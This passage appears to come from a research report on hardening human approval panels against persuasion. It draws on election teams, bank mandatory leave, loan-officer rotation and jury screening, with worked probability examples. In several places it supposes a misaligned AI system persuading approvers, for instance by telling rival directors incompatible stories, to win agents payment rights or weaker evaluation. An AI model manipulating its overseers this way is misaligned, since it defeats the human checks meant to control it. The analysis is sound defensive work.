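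Distance adds delay even when everyone is willing. Nine-to-five workdays in San Francisco, Paris and Tokyo never all overlap. A file sent from San Francisco at 10 a.m. waits about 14 hours for the Paris office to open. ICANN avoids this delay by bringing people together for scheduled ceremonies. That suits work done every three months but would be far too slow for suspending a dangerous agent.

A panel that needs every country's consent also gives each country a veto. If each of three equal pools supplies one approver, a government that controls everyone in one pool can block every request. If the three approvers were instead drawn at random from the combined pool, it could block about 70% of requests. Requiring consent from any four of five countries would prevent one country from blocking a request alone, and an attacker seeking approval would still need approvers from four countries.

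The threshold for the root key makes approval easier and blocking harder, because three of a site's seven officers are enough to activate a device, while five would have to refuse or stay away to prevent a normal ceremony. In April 2020, travel restrictions nearly kept that many away from Virginia.

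## Pairing approvers with opposed interests

Approvers from separate institutions may still have no particular reason to doubt a request. An organisation can give them one by pairing people with opposed interests, so that each looks for faults the other would rather overlook.

Suppose a company's sales director and finance director must both approve any large discount. The sales director's bonus depends on revenue and the finance director's on profit. A fraudster posing as a customer might have a 40% chance of persuading the sales director by promising a huge order, but only a 5% chance of persuading the finance director, whose bonus the discount would reduce. If the two chances are independent, the fraudster persuades both 2% of the time, compared with 16% for two sales directors.

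This works only if the request affects something the two compete over. The same directors would have no reason to disagree about letting an AI agent read the company's email, so for that request pairing them protects no better than pairing any two people.

### How two-party teams handle American ballots

American elections rely heavily on pairs of this kind. *Voting System Security Measures*, guidance from the federal Election Assistance Commission, which advises local election officials, lists poll workers and observers from both parties among the common precautions. The details vary by state, but a mail ballot with a coffee stain and an unclear mark might pass through four stages.

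First, workers move the ballot from a drop box to the counting centre. At least two witnesses, often from different parties, verify each handover. They may check seals and sign logs, so any of them can refuse to sign if a seal is broken.

When a scanner can't read a stained ballot, workers copy the voter's choices onto a clean one, which the machine counts. The Texas Secretary of State's *Ballot Duplication Guide* separates marking the new ballot from verifying it. If the verifier comes from the other party, they can compare the two ballots and object before anyone scans the copy. Officials also keep the original, as *Processing Mail-In Ballots* explains, so an auditor can repeat the comparison later.

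Next, someone has to decide what an unclear mark means, which is called adjudication. For example, the voter may have circled a name instead of filling in the oval beside it. When a two-party team adjudicates, both members see the same mark, and if they disagree, a supervisor or an election board typically decides. Rivalry is especially useful here because adjudication requires judgement.

The last stage is the canvass, the official check of the whole count. According to the Election Assistance Commission's *Guide to the Canvass*, it covers the eligibility of every ballot cast and counted, and the staff's work, including their custody forms. Where a two-party board certifies the result, its members mostly see totals and paperwork. A member who votes no can help delay an entire county's result, while a worker at an earlier stage can delay only one ballot or box.

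### Mixed polling teams in Bihar

The best evidence that a rival's presence changes what officials do comes from the Indian state of Bihar. In *Enfranchising Your Own?*, Neggers (2017) studied 5,561 polling stations there in the 2014 parliamentary election. The government assigned staff to stations at random, so stations with different kinds of teams were otherwise alike on average.

Religion and caste were closely tied to party in Bihar. About 64% of Muslims and about 64% of Yadavs, a lower-caste Hindu group, voted for the coalition led by the RJD. Most upper-caste Hindus voted for the rival coalition, led by the BJP. Neggers counted a team as mixed if it had at least one Muslim or Yadav officer. About a third of the teams were mixed.

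A mixed team shifted the margin between the coalitions by 2.3 percentage points towards the RJD's side, about an eighth of the average margin. The American Economic Association's *Bias at the polls* (2018), a summary of the published version, gives a slightly larger shift. It adds that placing a minority officer at every station would have reversed the results of about 7% of recent national and state races in Bihar.

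The officers' discretion seems to explain much of this. The effect was concentrated in areas where fewer people had voter identity cards and officers therefore had to judge more often who could vote. Neggers also gave officers descriptions of an imaginary voter that differed only in the name. Officers were 10 percentage points more likely to think the person would qualify to vote if the name suggested their own group.

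Around 85% of the mixed teams had just one minority officer, who could not outvote the others. But officers usually sat side by side, and any of them could complain to the national election authority, which could severely damage a colleague's career. A rival who can watch and report may therefore be useful even without a veto.

A shift towards the minority's coalition doesn't prove that mixed teams were fairer. Majority officers may have been lenient with their own group when no minority officer was present, or minority officers may have been too strict with the majority. Neggers says we can't know for certain whether diversity made the teams more impartial, but his survey of voters offers some evidence that it did. At stations without a minority officer, Muslims and Yadavs were less likely than others to be allowed to vote, and this gap disappeared at mixed stations.

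The gap also disappeared for voters who had an identity card. So giving officials less to decide can work as well as giving them a rival, and it doesn't depend on how the rivals feel about the request. However, the study measured loyalties that officers already had, so it doesn't show whether a persuader could have won over both sides of a team.

### Whether American officials favour their own party

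Pairing would add little if officials ran elections fairly on their own. In 21 US states, some or all counties elect their main local election administrator, often called a clerk, who runs as a member of a party. *How Partisan Is Local Election Administration?* (Ferrer, Geyn and Thompson, 2024) uses data on 5,880 elections for this job in 1,313 counties. It compares counties where a Democrat narrowly won with counties where a Republican did, because places with such close results should be similar in other ways.

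Ferrer and colleagues estimate that clerks gave their own party an advantage of less than 0.4 percentage points in presidential elections. Even clerks who no longer faced re-election did not noticeably help their party. The researchers think this is partly because clerks from the two parties agree more than the public does about how to run elections, and partly because clerks' policies have only modest effects on results.

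Most of these states also require clerks to appoint poll workers from both parties, so the study doesn't show what a partisan clerk would do without two-party teams of poll workers. In Ukraine, a party that controls the local election committees gains a few percentage points, according to earlier research by Herron that the paper cites.

An average can also hide a few officials who cheat on a large scale, as the researchers acknowledge. And the professional agreement that makes clerks fair could help a persuader, since clerks of both parties, like accountants at different firms, may believe the same false claim.

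### A refusal in Wayne County

Rivals can also refuse things they ought to approve. In 2020 the board of canvassers in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, had two Republicans and two Democrats. On 17 November the Republicans voted against certifying the county's election results. They cited precincts where the number of ballots didn't match the number of recorded voters, although these mismatches were tiny compared with Joe Biden's lead of more than 330,000 votes in the county.

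After hours of angry public comment, both Republicans changed their votes and the board certified the results unanimously. The next day they signed affidavits saying they wanted to take their votes back, but it was too late. In 2023 the Detroit News reported on recordings of a phone call from the night of the vote, in which Donald Trump and the chair of the Republican National Committee urged the two not to sign the certification. The call shows how hard a party may press its own members on a panel, though it came after the meeting and so can't explain their first refusal.

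An attacker who wanted a wrongful veto would have had to persuade only those two people, and party loyalty already inclined them toward it. Michigan had a fallback, because the state board of canvassers takes over if a county board fails to certify. In 2022, the state's voters also approved a constitutional amendment that requires canvassers to certify based only on the official vote records. This protects against refusal under pressure, but a canvasser who suspects that the records are false now has to rely on someone else, such as a court or an auditor, to act on the suspicion.

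### The Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Opening an investigation or making a rule takes four votes, according to Mondaq's *Federal Election Commission Loses Quorum*, so neither party can use the agency against the other without a vote from at least one opponent. If all six members vote with their parties, the 3–3 tie blocks action, which in enforcement cases benefits the accused.

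Vacancies have been an even bigger obstacle. The FEC fell below the four members it needs for a quorum when a Republican, Allen Dickerson, left at the end of April 2025, and since October 2025 it has had only two, both Democrats. It has resolved no enforcement cases since losing its quorum, according to CBS News' *The nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). In the 12 months before that, it closed 180. The backlog grew from 154 to 307 cases in a year. In July 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in Congress asked the FEC to help stop AI chatbots from misinforming voters, and one commissioner replied that the FEC could not proceed.

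The president nominated two Republicans to the FEC in February 2026. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee sent their names to the full Senate on 1 December in a party-line vote, but the FEC still had no quorum. In a letter quoted in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026), ten former commissioners, including Dickerson, had urged the Senate to act. They wrote that the two-party design protects against partisan control "only when the Commission has a bipartisan quorum".

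Even if the Senate confirms both nominees, the commission will have four members and need four votes, so any one of them could block a decision. If each commissioner had an independent 10% chance of being compromised, an attacker would have a 34% chance of being able to block a given decision. With all six seats filled, the attacker would need three commissioners to refuse, and the chance would fall to 1.6%.

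Whoever fills the seats can therefore disable the panel without persuading anyone on it, and may also be able to weaken the rivalry between its members. The Election Assistance Commission has four seats, with at most two for each party. KBIA's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026) reports that in July 2026 President Trump dismissed its two Democrats and the last Republican resigned, leaving it with no members. By custom, both parties help choose the nominees, but Truthout's *In the Wake of Supreme Court Rulings, Trump Purges Federal Election Agency* points out that the president could try to nominate Democrats who are acceptable to him.

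A company that pairs an approver from sales with one from finance has the same weakness if the chief executive picks both. Each department could instead choose its own approver, and name a substitute in advance so that a vacancy doesn't halt approvals.

### Giving each rival a different reason

Rivals can approve the same action for opposite reasons. Suppose an attacker wants an AI agent to have the power to set discounts. The attacker tells the sales director that the agent will offer discounts more freely and close more deals, and tells the finance director that it will stop the sales staff from giving money away. Each director approves, thinking that the other has lost. If each message has a 40% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the attacker persuades both directors 16% of the time, the same as for two independent approvers who aren't rivals but are equally easy to persuade.

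Politicians who tell different audiences different things risk someone comparing their speeches. An AI system that talks to each director privately runs less of that risk. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion on individuals rather than rival pairs, so it is unknown how often such a system would persuade both directors.

The company could ask both directors to write down their reasons before either sees the other's, and then exchange them. In this example one expects more discounts and the other expects fewer, so at least one of them has been misled. Writing separately also stops one director from following the other. But the exchange won't expose an attacker whose two stories are compatible, for example if the agent really could both close more deals and reduce paperwork for the accountants.

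Rival approvers have the same interest in some requests. Two people from opposing parties who count the votes in a local referendum on a new stadium may both want the stadium. The FEC's members could face a similar problem when politicians ask how they may spend campaign money. Recently, a Republican asked about paying for childcare, and a Democrat's office asked about paying for defence lawyers. Both requests may deserve approval, but commissioners from either party who wanted to please their own politicians would have the same motive to approve them.

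### Developers and outside evaluators

For decisions about AI, the obvious pair is a developer and an outside evaluator. The developer earns money by releasing a model, while the evaluator's reputation suffers if it misses a danger. The evaluator would need a veto, not just the right to publish a report. How much their interests conflict would depend on the request.

| Request | Developer's likely interest | Evaluator's likely interest | Opposed? |
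|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model on schedule | Earn revenue sooner | Avoid blame for a missed danger | Usually |
| Give the evaluator more internal records | Keep secrets and avoid embarrassment | Get better evidence | Usually |
| Let an AI system do most of the evaluation | Finish sooner | Save scarce staff time | Rarely |
| Describe a test as proof that a model is safe | Reassure customers | Promote its own methods | Less than they should be |

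Paying evaluators from a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, would make them less likely to judge a release leniently to secure their next contract. It wouldn't help with the third request, which a misaligned AI system might particularly want approved, because approving it would still save both sides time.

A rival developer would have a stronger motive to find fault with a release, but it would also have a motive to block a safe one, and it might learn trade secrets from the file. If the request were for a looser safety rule across the whole industry, both developers could gain from approving it.

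## Rotation and compulsory absence

A company has to decide how long its approvers serve, as well as whom to choose. It can rotate them, or require each one to take time off while someone else does the work. Either way, an attacker has less time to persuade any one approver, and the replacement may find what the previous approver hid.

Shorter terms help only against an attacker who needs a long time to persuade an approver. If that takes three months of friendly contact, a company that replaces its approvers every month would defeat the attacker, unless it publishes next year's schedule and so lets the attacker start early. Monthly replacement would do little against an AI system that can change some people's minds in a 14-minute conversation. Rotation can also reveal what an approver hid, and most of the evidence for this benefit comes from banks.

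### What two weeks away can uncover

The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), a letter known as SR 96-37, advises banks to keep employees such as traders and staff who send wire transfers away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, because most frauds and embezzlements require the wrongdoer's continual presence. The Federal Reserve wrote the letter after illegal activities had caused significant trading losses. In October 2025 it revised the guidance attached to the letter, but only to remove references to reputational risk.

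Suppose a clerk steals a $10,000 payment from one customer and hides the gap by crediting that customer with the next customer's money. The second account is now short, so the clerk has to be at work to cover it with a third customer's payment, and so on for as long as the theft stays hidden.

The absence has to be unbroken, because a clerk who took ten separate days off could repair the records in between. The bank also has to cut off remote access, or the clerk could alter the entries from home. The Federal Reserve adds that colleagues should not carry out the absent clerk's instructions, since the clerk could phone one of them and ask her to credit a payment to a particular account.

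Someone else must do the work while a clerk is on holiday. If the payments pile up instead, the clerk can resume any fraud afterwards. *Internal Routine and Controls*, a 2004 chapter of the FDIC's manual for bank examiners, warns that the benefit may disappear completely if nobody takes over the duties. A replacement handles the records and answers customers who ask why their balance is wrong.

The absence must last long enough for pending transactions to clear. If a payment takes three weeks to settle, a clerk who is away for two will be back in time to explain any problem.

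Banks may move people to other assignments instead of sending them on leave, and the Federal Reserve suggests that small banks might rotate duties continuously. Managers can grant exceptions if they document them and tell the internal auditors. They should grant them cautiously, because an employee the bank can't spare for two weeks may also have the most control over its records.

The same conditions would suit a manager who approves large payments. Her substitute would have to decide for himself, because the company wouldn't get a second opinion if he phoned her to ask what she would have done.

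### Losses with and without compulsory leave

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), compares organisations that use rotation or compulsory leave with organisations that don't. It covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, all involving people who abused their jobs to enrich themselves. The survey treats rotation and compulsory leave as one control, which was in place in 27% of cases. The table compares it with two of the other 17 controls in the survey.

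| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or compulsory leave | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Employee support programmes | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 months | 12 months |

Organisations with compulsory leave probably differ in other ways from those without it, so we can't conclude that compulsory leave halves losses. All 18 controls were associated with lower median losses, including support programmes, which help staff with personal problems and aren't designed to catch thieves. These programmes may remove some motives for theft, but part of the difference in losses probably arises because well-run organisations tend to have many controls at once.

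Larger organisations were more likely to have rotation or compulsory leave, with 32% of those with at least 100 employees having it, compared with 8% of smaller ones. But size alone can't explain much of the gap in losses, because the median loss ranged only from $100,000 to $126,000 across the survey's four size groups.

The survey also leaves out undiscovered frauds, which could distort the comparison. Suppose investigators know of three frauds, of $100,000, $130,000 and $200,000, so the median is $130,000. If compulsory leave then exposes two thefts of $20,000 and $30,000, the median falls to $100,000, although the larger frauds cost as much as before. The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because the survey omits frauds that compulsory leave deterred.

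One other result fits the Federal Reserve's reasoning. ACFE reports a median loss of $250,000 in cases where the fraudster had refused to take holidays, compared with $104,000 for all cases. This is also a correlation, but it is what you would expect if some large frauds need constant attention.

### Loan officers who expected a successor

Stronger evidence comes from a bank where the timing of rotation had little to do with how well each borrower was doing. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied a multinational bank's lending in Argentina, using records on 1,248 firms and 100 loan officers. Each firm had one officer, who recommended how much to lend and rated the firm's default risk every month. The bank's policy was to reassign each firm to a different officer after about three years.

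An officer whose borrower was in trouble had a reason to keep quiet, because the trouble reflected badly on her own lending. To tell whether officers were hiding bad news, the researchers checked how well the officers' ratings predicted later defaults, controlling for the ratings other banks gave the same firms at the same time. If a firm's finances had simply worsened, the other banks' ratings should have changed too.

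At the end of a bank officer's first year with a firm, firms rated 2 were about 20 percentage points more likely to default within a year than firms rated 1, the safest rating. By the end of the second year, the two ratings no longer predicted different default risks. During the third year, as rotation approached, the difference rose to 28 points and the ratings became less optimistic.

The prospect of a successor seems to have been enough to produce this pattern, since officers who stayed on after the three years had shown it beforehand too. Ratings that a computer calculated from the firms' accounts and payment records did not show it, which suggests that the change was in the officers' candour.

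The officers' careers help to explain why. An officer who downgraded a firm in her third year of managing it went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. If her successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. The successor could report the problem in the first six months without harming their own career, because someone else had made the loan. In the published version, Hertzberg and colleagues add that rotation made the bank's lending decisions more sensitive to officers' reports.

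The study covers one bank and has no comparison group without rotation, so it can't show whether three years was the best interval. *Costs of Job Rotation*, which also uses loan data, finds that rotation can hurt performance, partly because a bank may not know whether the old officer or the new one is to blame.

Hertzberg and colleagues mention that laws in France, Germany, Italy and the United States also require rotation of audit partners, the people in charge of company audits. They noted in 2008 that rotation was widespread but nobody had shown that it improved incentives. Their results concern loan officers and may not carry over to auditors. A new partner from the same firm has less freedom to expose a predecessor's mistakes than a new loan officer did, because doing so could embarrass the firm and lose it the client. Replacing the whole firm would remove that conflict, but the new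 auditors would have to learn the business from the beginning.

### Bribery when partners keep changing

Rotation can also make bribery harder by breaking up relationships. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested this with students in Bonn, after the German government had decided to rotate officials in sensitive posts. In each of 30 rounds, a student playing a firm could offer money to one playing an official. The official then chose between an honest option and one that favored the firm. The second option gave the firm 20 more talers (the game's currency) but cost the official 6 and each of the 16 other participants 3. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would be thrown out of the game and lose their earnings.

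In an earlier experiment with the same rules, each firm faced the same official throughout. When Abbink instead matched firms and officials at random every round, the average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65. Officials chose the harmful option in 14.3% of rounds, compared with 43.3% when the pairs were fixed. They were less likely to help the firm in return for a bribe, but did not refuse bribes noticeably more often. A firm couldn't reward a helpful official in the next round or punish one who had kept the money and done nothing.

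Real rotation is less thorough than in Abbink's experiment. A company can't provide a new approver for every request, and an outsider may know exactly who the new one is, whereas Abbink's participants never knew whom they were facing. Each firm was matched with one of only three officials, so the same pairs often met again without realising it.

Later experiments broadly agree. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020), rotation didn't change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020), players acting as officials in both countries returned favours less often when their partners changed.

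### A false belief leaves less to find

People who agree on a bribe can't go to court if one of them breaks the deal, so they need some reason to trust each other. A persuaded approver has made no deal with the attacker and expects no reward. She approves the request because she believes that doing so is right. The distrust that reduced harmful decisions in Abbink's experiment would therefore not protect a company against persuasion.

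A successor also has less to discover when an approver has been persuaded than when a clerk has stolen. The theft leaves a customer's account short, and anyone who does the clerk's work properly may notice. Suppose instead that a manager approved payment rights for an AI agent because months of conversation with an AI system convinced her that such agents are safe. The file contains her honest reasons and the payments match the records, so she can take two weeks off without worrying about what her replacement will find.

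The threat of a successor led the loan officers to admit bad news, but she has none to admit. It might make her check the request more carefully in case her successor disagrees, though the study in Argentina gives little support for this. The computer's ratings predicted defaults about equally well throughout, so Hertzberg and colleagues thought that officers collected information just as diligently when rotation was far off. The threat of rotation changed how much of that information they reported.

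A successor can still help if the persuaded manager relied on a false claim. If she believed that a supplier had changed its bank account, her successor can phone the supplier to check. If she relied on a judgement, such as whether an agent is trustworthy enough to make payments, her successor may just disagree, and the company then has to decide who is right.

Mass persuasion may also give the successor the same false belief. In the earlier example of a campaign with a 5% chance of winning over 60 of the 100 managers, a manager drawn at random has a 7.75% chance of being compromised. But if all three members of a panel are compromised and have approved a bad request, the campaign has almost certainly succeeded, so a manager drawn from the rest of the pool to replace one of them has about a 58% chance of being compromised too. The successor is therefore least likely to notice a mistake when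 the whole panel has made it.

The company could improve these odds by choosing the successor from a pool with separate exposure, such as the staff of its bank or accounting firm. It could also ask the successor to decide some requests the absent manager had already handled, with the decisions and reasons removed. Showing the reasons first would expose the successor to the same arguments that persuaded the manager. If the successor refuses far more of these requests than the manager did, someone should find out why, although the successor could be the one who is wrong.

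Two weeks away might also weaken the belief itself, if the persuasion stops during that time. In Coppock's experiments, at least half of the effect had faded after ten days. A bank can cut an absent employee's access to its payment system, but it may be unable to control the AI assistant she uses on her own phone. Everyone who stayed at work could also repeat the same arguments to her when she returns.

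### Fixed and unpredictable dates

Employees usually know when their holidays are, so a dishonest one can prepare. The clerk could pay back some of the money or arrange for nothing suspicious to fall due during the absence. India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, tries to prevent this. Its *Mandatory Leave for Employees Posted in Sensitive Positions or Areas of Operation* (2021) requires banks to send such employees on leave every year for at least ten working days in a row, without telling them beforehand. While on leave, they lose access to everything work-related except ordinary company email. They could still email instructions to a colleague, and the circular, unlike the Federal Reserve's guidance, doesn't advise colleagues not to act on them.

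Moving officers without notice prevents an orderly handover, and it isn't clearly better than rotating them on a schedule. The loan officers in Argentina knew roughly when they would move, so they could hide bad news in the second year and report it in the third. An officer who might have to move at any time couldn't safely wait. But if the bank had kept an average term of three years and given officers the same chance of moving each month, that chance would have been only about 3%. For most of the actual three years, the monthly chance was below 5%, and officers still hid bad news. It rose above 15% in the last three months. A constant 15% chance would mean an average term of less than seven months. Nobody has tested whether officers would respond to a constant threat in the same way as to an approaching date.

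An unpredictable date has a clearer advantage against targeted persuasion. An attacker who spends months cultivating one approver may find that she has been rotated out the day before the request, and can't cultivate her successor in advance without knowing who it will be. If the attacker has already reached the whole pool, neither the date nor the successor's name matters much.

Frequent rotation can help a patient attacker, because each new panel is another chance to resubmit a refused request. With 60 of the 100 managers compromised and three consents required, a single panel that serves all year has a 21% chance of being compromised. If the company draws a new panel every month, the chance that at least one of the twelve is compromised is 94%. Refused requests would therefore have to go back to the managers who refused them, even if those managers' terms have ended.

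## Screening approvers and moving the decision elsewhere

A company that suspects a campaign has influenced its managers can question them before choosing a panel and exclude those who seem affected. It can also pass the decision to people the campaign hasn't reached. Criminal courts have the longest experience with both methods, because news of a notorious crime can turn a whole town against a defendant months before anyone chooses the jury.

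### How courts handle a jury pool that has followed the case

American courts question prospective jurors and dismiss some of them before a trial begins, a process called *voir dire*. Judges have broad discretion over how to conduct it (McCoy, 2021). In a well-publicised case, the court often sends out a questionnaire first and then questions the remaining people in person. Lawyers for either side can ask the judge to dismiss someone for a stated reason, such as a fixed belief that the defendant is guilty. They can also strike a limited number of people without giving a reason (a peremptory challenge).

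A judge who doubts that questioning will be enough can grant a change of venue, which moves the trial to another county or district. The judge can also keep the trial in place and bring in jurors from elsewhere, so that the jurors travel instead of the witnesses. For Bill Cosby's first trial in 2017, Pennsylvania brought jurors about 300 miles from the Pittsburgh area. The judge can also delay the trial and hope that memories fade and tempers cool.

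A company could do something similar in each case. It could interview its managers, send the request to another institution's approvers, invite those approvers to study the file at its own offices, or wait a few months.

### Convictions the Supreme Court overturned

Moving a trial achieves little if people in the new place read the same newspapers. In *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961, on FindLaw), Indiana had charged Leslie Irvin with murder after six killings around Evansville, and the authorities announced that he had confessed to all six. His lawyer got the trial moved, but only to the next county, where newspapers carrying the same stories reached about 95% of homes. State law allowed only one move, and the court refused him a second.

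The court called 430 people and dismissed 268 of them for fixed opinions about his guilt. Almost 90% of those questioned on the point had some opinion, ranging from suspicion to certainty. Eight of the twelve jurors chosen still said they thought he was guilty, though each promised to be impartial. The Supreme Court ruled that jurors may know about a case and even have an opinion, as long as they can set it aside and decide on the evidence. But it didn't trust these eight to do so and threw out the conviction.

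The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Rideau v. Louisiana* (1963) and ruled without examining the jurors' answers. A local television station had shown a film three times in which Wilbert Rideau, in jail and without a lawyer, confessed to a sheriff that he had committed a robbery, a kidnapping and a murder. The audiences were about 24,000, 53,000 and 29,000, in a parish (Louisiana's term for a county) of about 150,000 people. The film therefore reached between about 35% and 71% of residents, depending on how many people watched more than once. The Court held that the film had in effect been Rideau's trial, and that he was entitled to jurors from a community that hadn't seen it.

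Two dissenting justices objected that nobody had shown that the film affected the jury. Only three jurors had seen it, almost two months before the trial, and they said they could set it aside. But the majority's approach suits mass persuasion better because it depends on what people saw, not on whether they feel biased. *State v. Rideau* (1964) reports that before the retrial, the district attorney sought to move the case beyond the television station's range, but the limits of an AI assistant's reach are much harder to find.

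The publicity in *Sheppard v. Maxwell* (1966) reached the general public and also helped outsiders find individual jurors. Ohio officials suspected Sam Sheppard, a doctor, of killing his wife. They questioned him without a lawyer for more than five hours at a televised inquest in a gymnasium, in front of several hundred spectators. More than three weeks before the trial, newspapers printed the names and addresses of prospective jurors, according to Justia's summary. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and said that judges facing such publicity should postpone the trial or move it.

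### Why later trials stayed where they were

The Court has since put more trust in screening. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, a Houston jury convicted its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, on 19 counts. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), also on FindLaw, the Court rejected his argument that publicity and local anger had made the trial unfair. Four facts weighed against him:

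- More than 4.5 million people in the Houston area were eligible for jury service.
- The news stories were unkind but contained nothing like a televised confession.
- More than four years had passed between Enron's bankruptcy and the trial.
- The jury acquitted him on nine other counts.

A large pool is weak protection by itself. If 90% of 4.5 million people were biased, 450,000 would be impartial, but a randomly drawn jury would still be mostly biased unless the court could identify the impartial people. Houston's size probably helped mainly because no single newspaper dominated the city. The Houston Chronicle reached less than a third of occupied households, compared with the 95% coverage in Irvin's case. An AI system that talks to each person separately could reach as large a share of a city as of a village.

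The trial court had sent 400 people a 77-question form, much of it written by Skilling's lawyers, and excused about 200 of them for hardship, bias or disability. When another defendant pleaded guilty three weeks before the trial, the judge postponed it by two weeks. He then questioned people one at a time and had enough jurors by the end of the day.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, thought the judge had believed prospective jurors too readily. When he asked the whole group whether anyone would struggle to be fair, only two said yes. Individual questioning then exposed disqualifying bias in several others who had stayed silent. One woman said she couldn't tell whether she could presume a defendant innocent. She eventually agreed she could acquit if she had a reasonable doubt, and the judge kept her in the pool because "she tried".

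Sotomayor also doubted that the acquittals proved the jury impartial. Jurors who sincerely think they are fair may acquit when there is almost no evidence but still resolve close questions against the defendant. Similarly, a manager who refuses an obviously forged invoice may still be too ready to give an AI agent payment rights.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Tsarnaev* (2022) concerned one of the two brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013. The trial court called 1,373 people, cut them to 256 with a 100-question form, and spent three weeks questioning them in person to find 12 jurors. The form asked which news sources people followed and whether the coverage had led them to form an opinion. But the judge refused to make everyone list the facts they had learned about the case, because he expected the answers to be unmanageable and to show what people knew rather than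 whether they were biased. An appeals court held that he should have asked about the content of the coverage, but the Supreme Court ruled that the choice was his.

For approvers, the question the judge rejected might be more useful than the ones the judge allowed. A manager may be wrong about whether she is biased, but if she lists what she has heard about AI agents, someone can check those claims. If a dozen managers cite the same false statistic, the company has a clue about its source.

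### How much publicity changes verdicts

Kerr (1994), in *Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors*, reports that systematic research shows publicity can bias verdicts. Many judges and lawyers think it rarely affects the outcome of a trial, but Kerr objects that they rely largely on personal experience and anecdote. Most of the research uses mock trials, in which researchers give some participants news stories about a case, show everyone the same trial, and compare the verdicts.

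The Jury Expert (2014), citing a 1999 meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues, reports that people who have seen negative publicity about a defendant are more likely to find the defendant guilty. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a Purdue University master's thesis, combined 98 results and found that sympathetic publicity has the opposite effect. The size of the effect varied with factors including the type of crime, the medium and the delay before the verdict. It also differed between published and unpublished work, so the published experiments alone may give a misleading estimate.

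Which side the stories criticized made a large difference in an experiment by Ruva and Coy. They formed 96 mock juries from 495 people and based the trial on a real case against a babysitter. The University of South Florida reports that juries acquitted every time when all their members had read stories critical of the prosecution, and convicted 38% of the time when all had read stories critical of the defendant.

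Jon Bruschke, a communication researcher, thinks the effect of pretrial publicity on jurors is greatly exaggerated. He argues in Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity* that mock jurors give their verdicts unrealistically soon after reading news stories about the case. In real federal murder trials, conviction rates were about the same with heavy publicity as with none. But judges take more precautions in famous cases and the defendants may have better lawyers, which weakens the comparison.

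*Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014) used a more realistic design, based on a real trial and including 115 community members who had come across the coverage in everyday life. It presents its results as a partial answer to courts' doubts that the effects last and that laboratory findings apply in the real world.

A company cannot use any of these studies to estimate how many of its approvers a campaign would compromise. Jurors hear lawyers for both sides over days or months, while an approver may see only the requester's file. That could make approvers easier to influence, though they also know more about the subject than jurors do.

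### Whether questions, instructions or discussion remove the bias

Judges often ask jurors whether they can put aside what they have heard, and tell them to decide only on the evidence. Both practices have limited effect, according to Temple Law School's *Your Bias Is Rubbing Off on Me* (2019), a summary of Ruva and Coy's study.

General warnings about bias may not help either. *Trial by Tabloid* (2022) tested a video that a federal court in Washington state had made to reduce jurors' unconscious biases. In the study, 330 students read either publicity about a murder case or unrelated articles. About nine days later, some watched the video before seeing the trial. Those who had read the publicity were more likely to convict, and the video did not reduce this effect.

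Deliberation can strengthen jurors' bias, although courts also hope that jurors will correct one another. Jurors who have all read the same stories tend to favour the same verdict from the start, and if the majority usually wins, discussion strengthens that bias, as Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* explains. Bias can also spread during discussion to jurors who never saw the publicity. An earlier experiment by Ruva and Guenther, with 648 mock jurors, also found some spread, but juries that mixed people exposed to opposite slants could end up less biased (Palo Alto University summarises the study).

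This offers some support for pairing rivals, provided they have heard different things. An attacker who reaches the whole pool would try to make sure they all hear the same thing.

Screening is difficult mainly because people may not notice their own bias. *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions* (2024), a review chapter, says that many jurors believe they can ignore what they have read or heard, but typically they can't. Asking people whether something has influenced them will therefore mostly catch those who know it has and are willing to admit it, and a persuaded manager could pass the screen without lying.

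### What an imperfect screen achieves

Suppose an attacker has compromised 40% of a very large pool. A screen removes half of the compromised people but wrongly removes 10% of the others. For every 100 people in the original pool, 20 compromised and 54 uncompromised people remain, so the compromised share falls to 27%. The chance that three approvers drawn at random are all compromised falls from 6.4% to about 2%.

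If the screen removes a fraction s of the compromised people and a fraction f of the others, it multiplies the odds that any one approver is compromised by (1 − s)/(1 − f). In the example, the odds fall from 40:60 to 20:54. If s and f are equal, the screen makes the pool smaller but no safer, and if f is larger than s, screening increases the risk.

| Compromised share before screening | Compromised people removed | Others wrongly removed | Compromised share after | Risk for three approvers before | Risk after |
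|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 6% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 27% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 69% | 51% | 33% |
| 40% | 10% | 30% | 46% | 6.4% | 9.8% |

Screening helps less when a campaign has compromised more of the pool. The same screen cuts the risk to about a fifth of its unscreened level when 10% of the pool is compromised, but only to about two-thirds when 80% is.

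If a company excluded everyone with strong views about AI agents (bottom row), it would remove many long-standing sceptics. It might keep managers whom a campaign had gradually won over, because they might describe themselves as open-minded. Courts run a similar risk when they prefer jurors who say they have no opinion.

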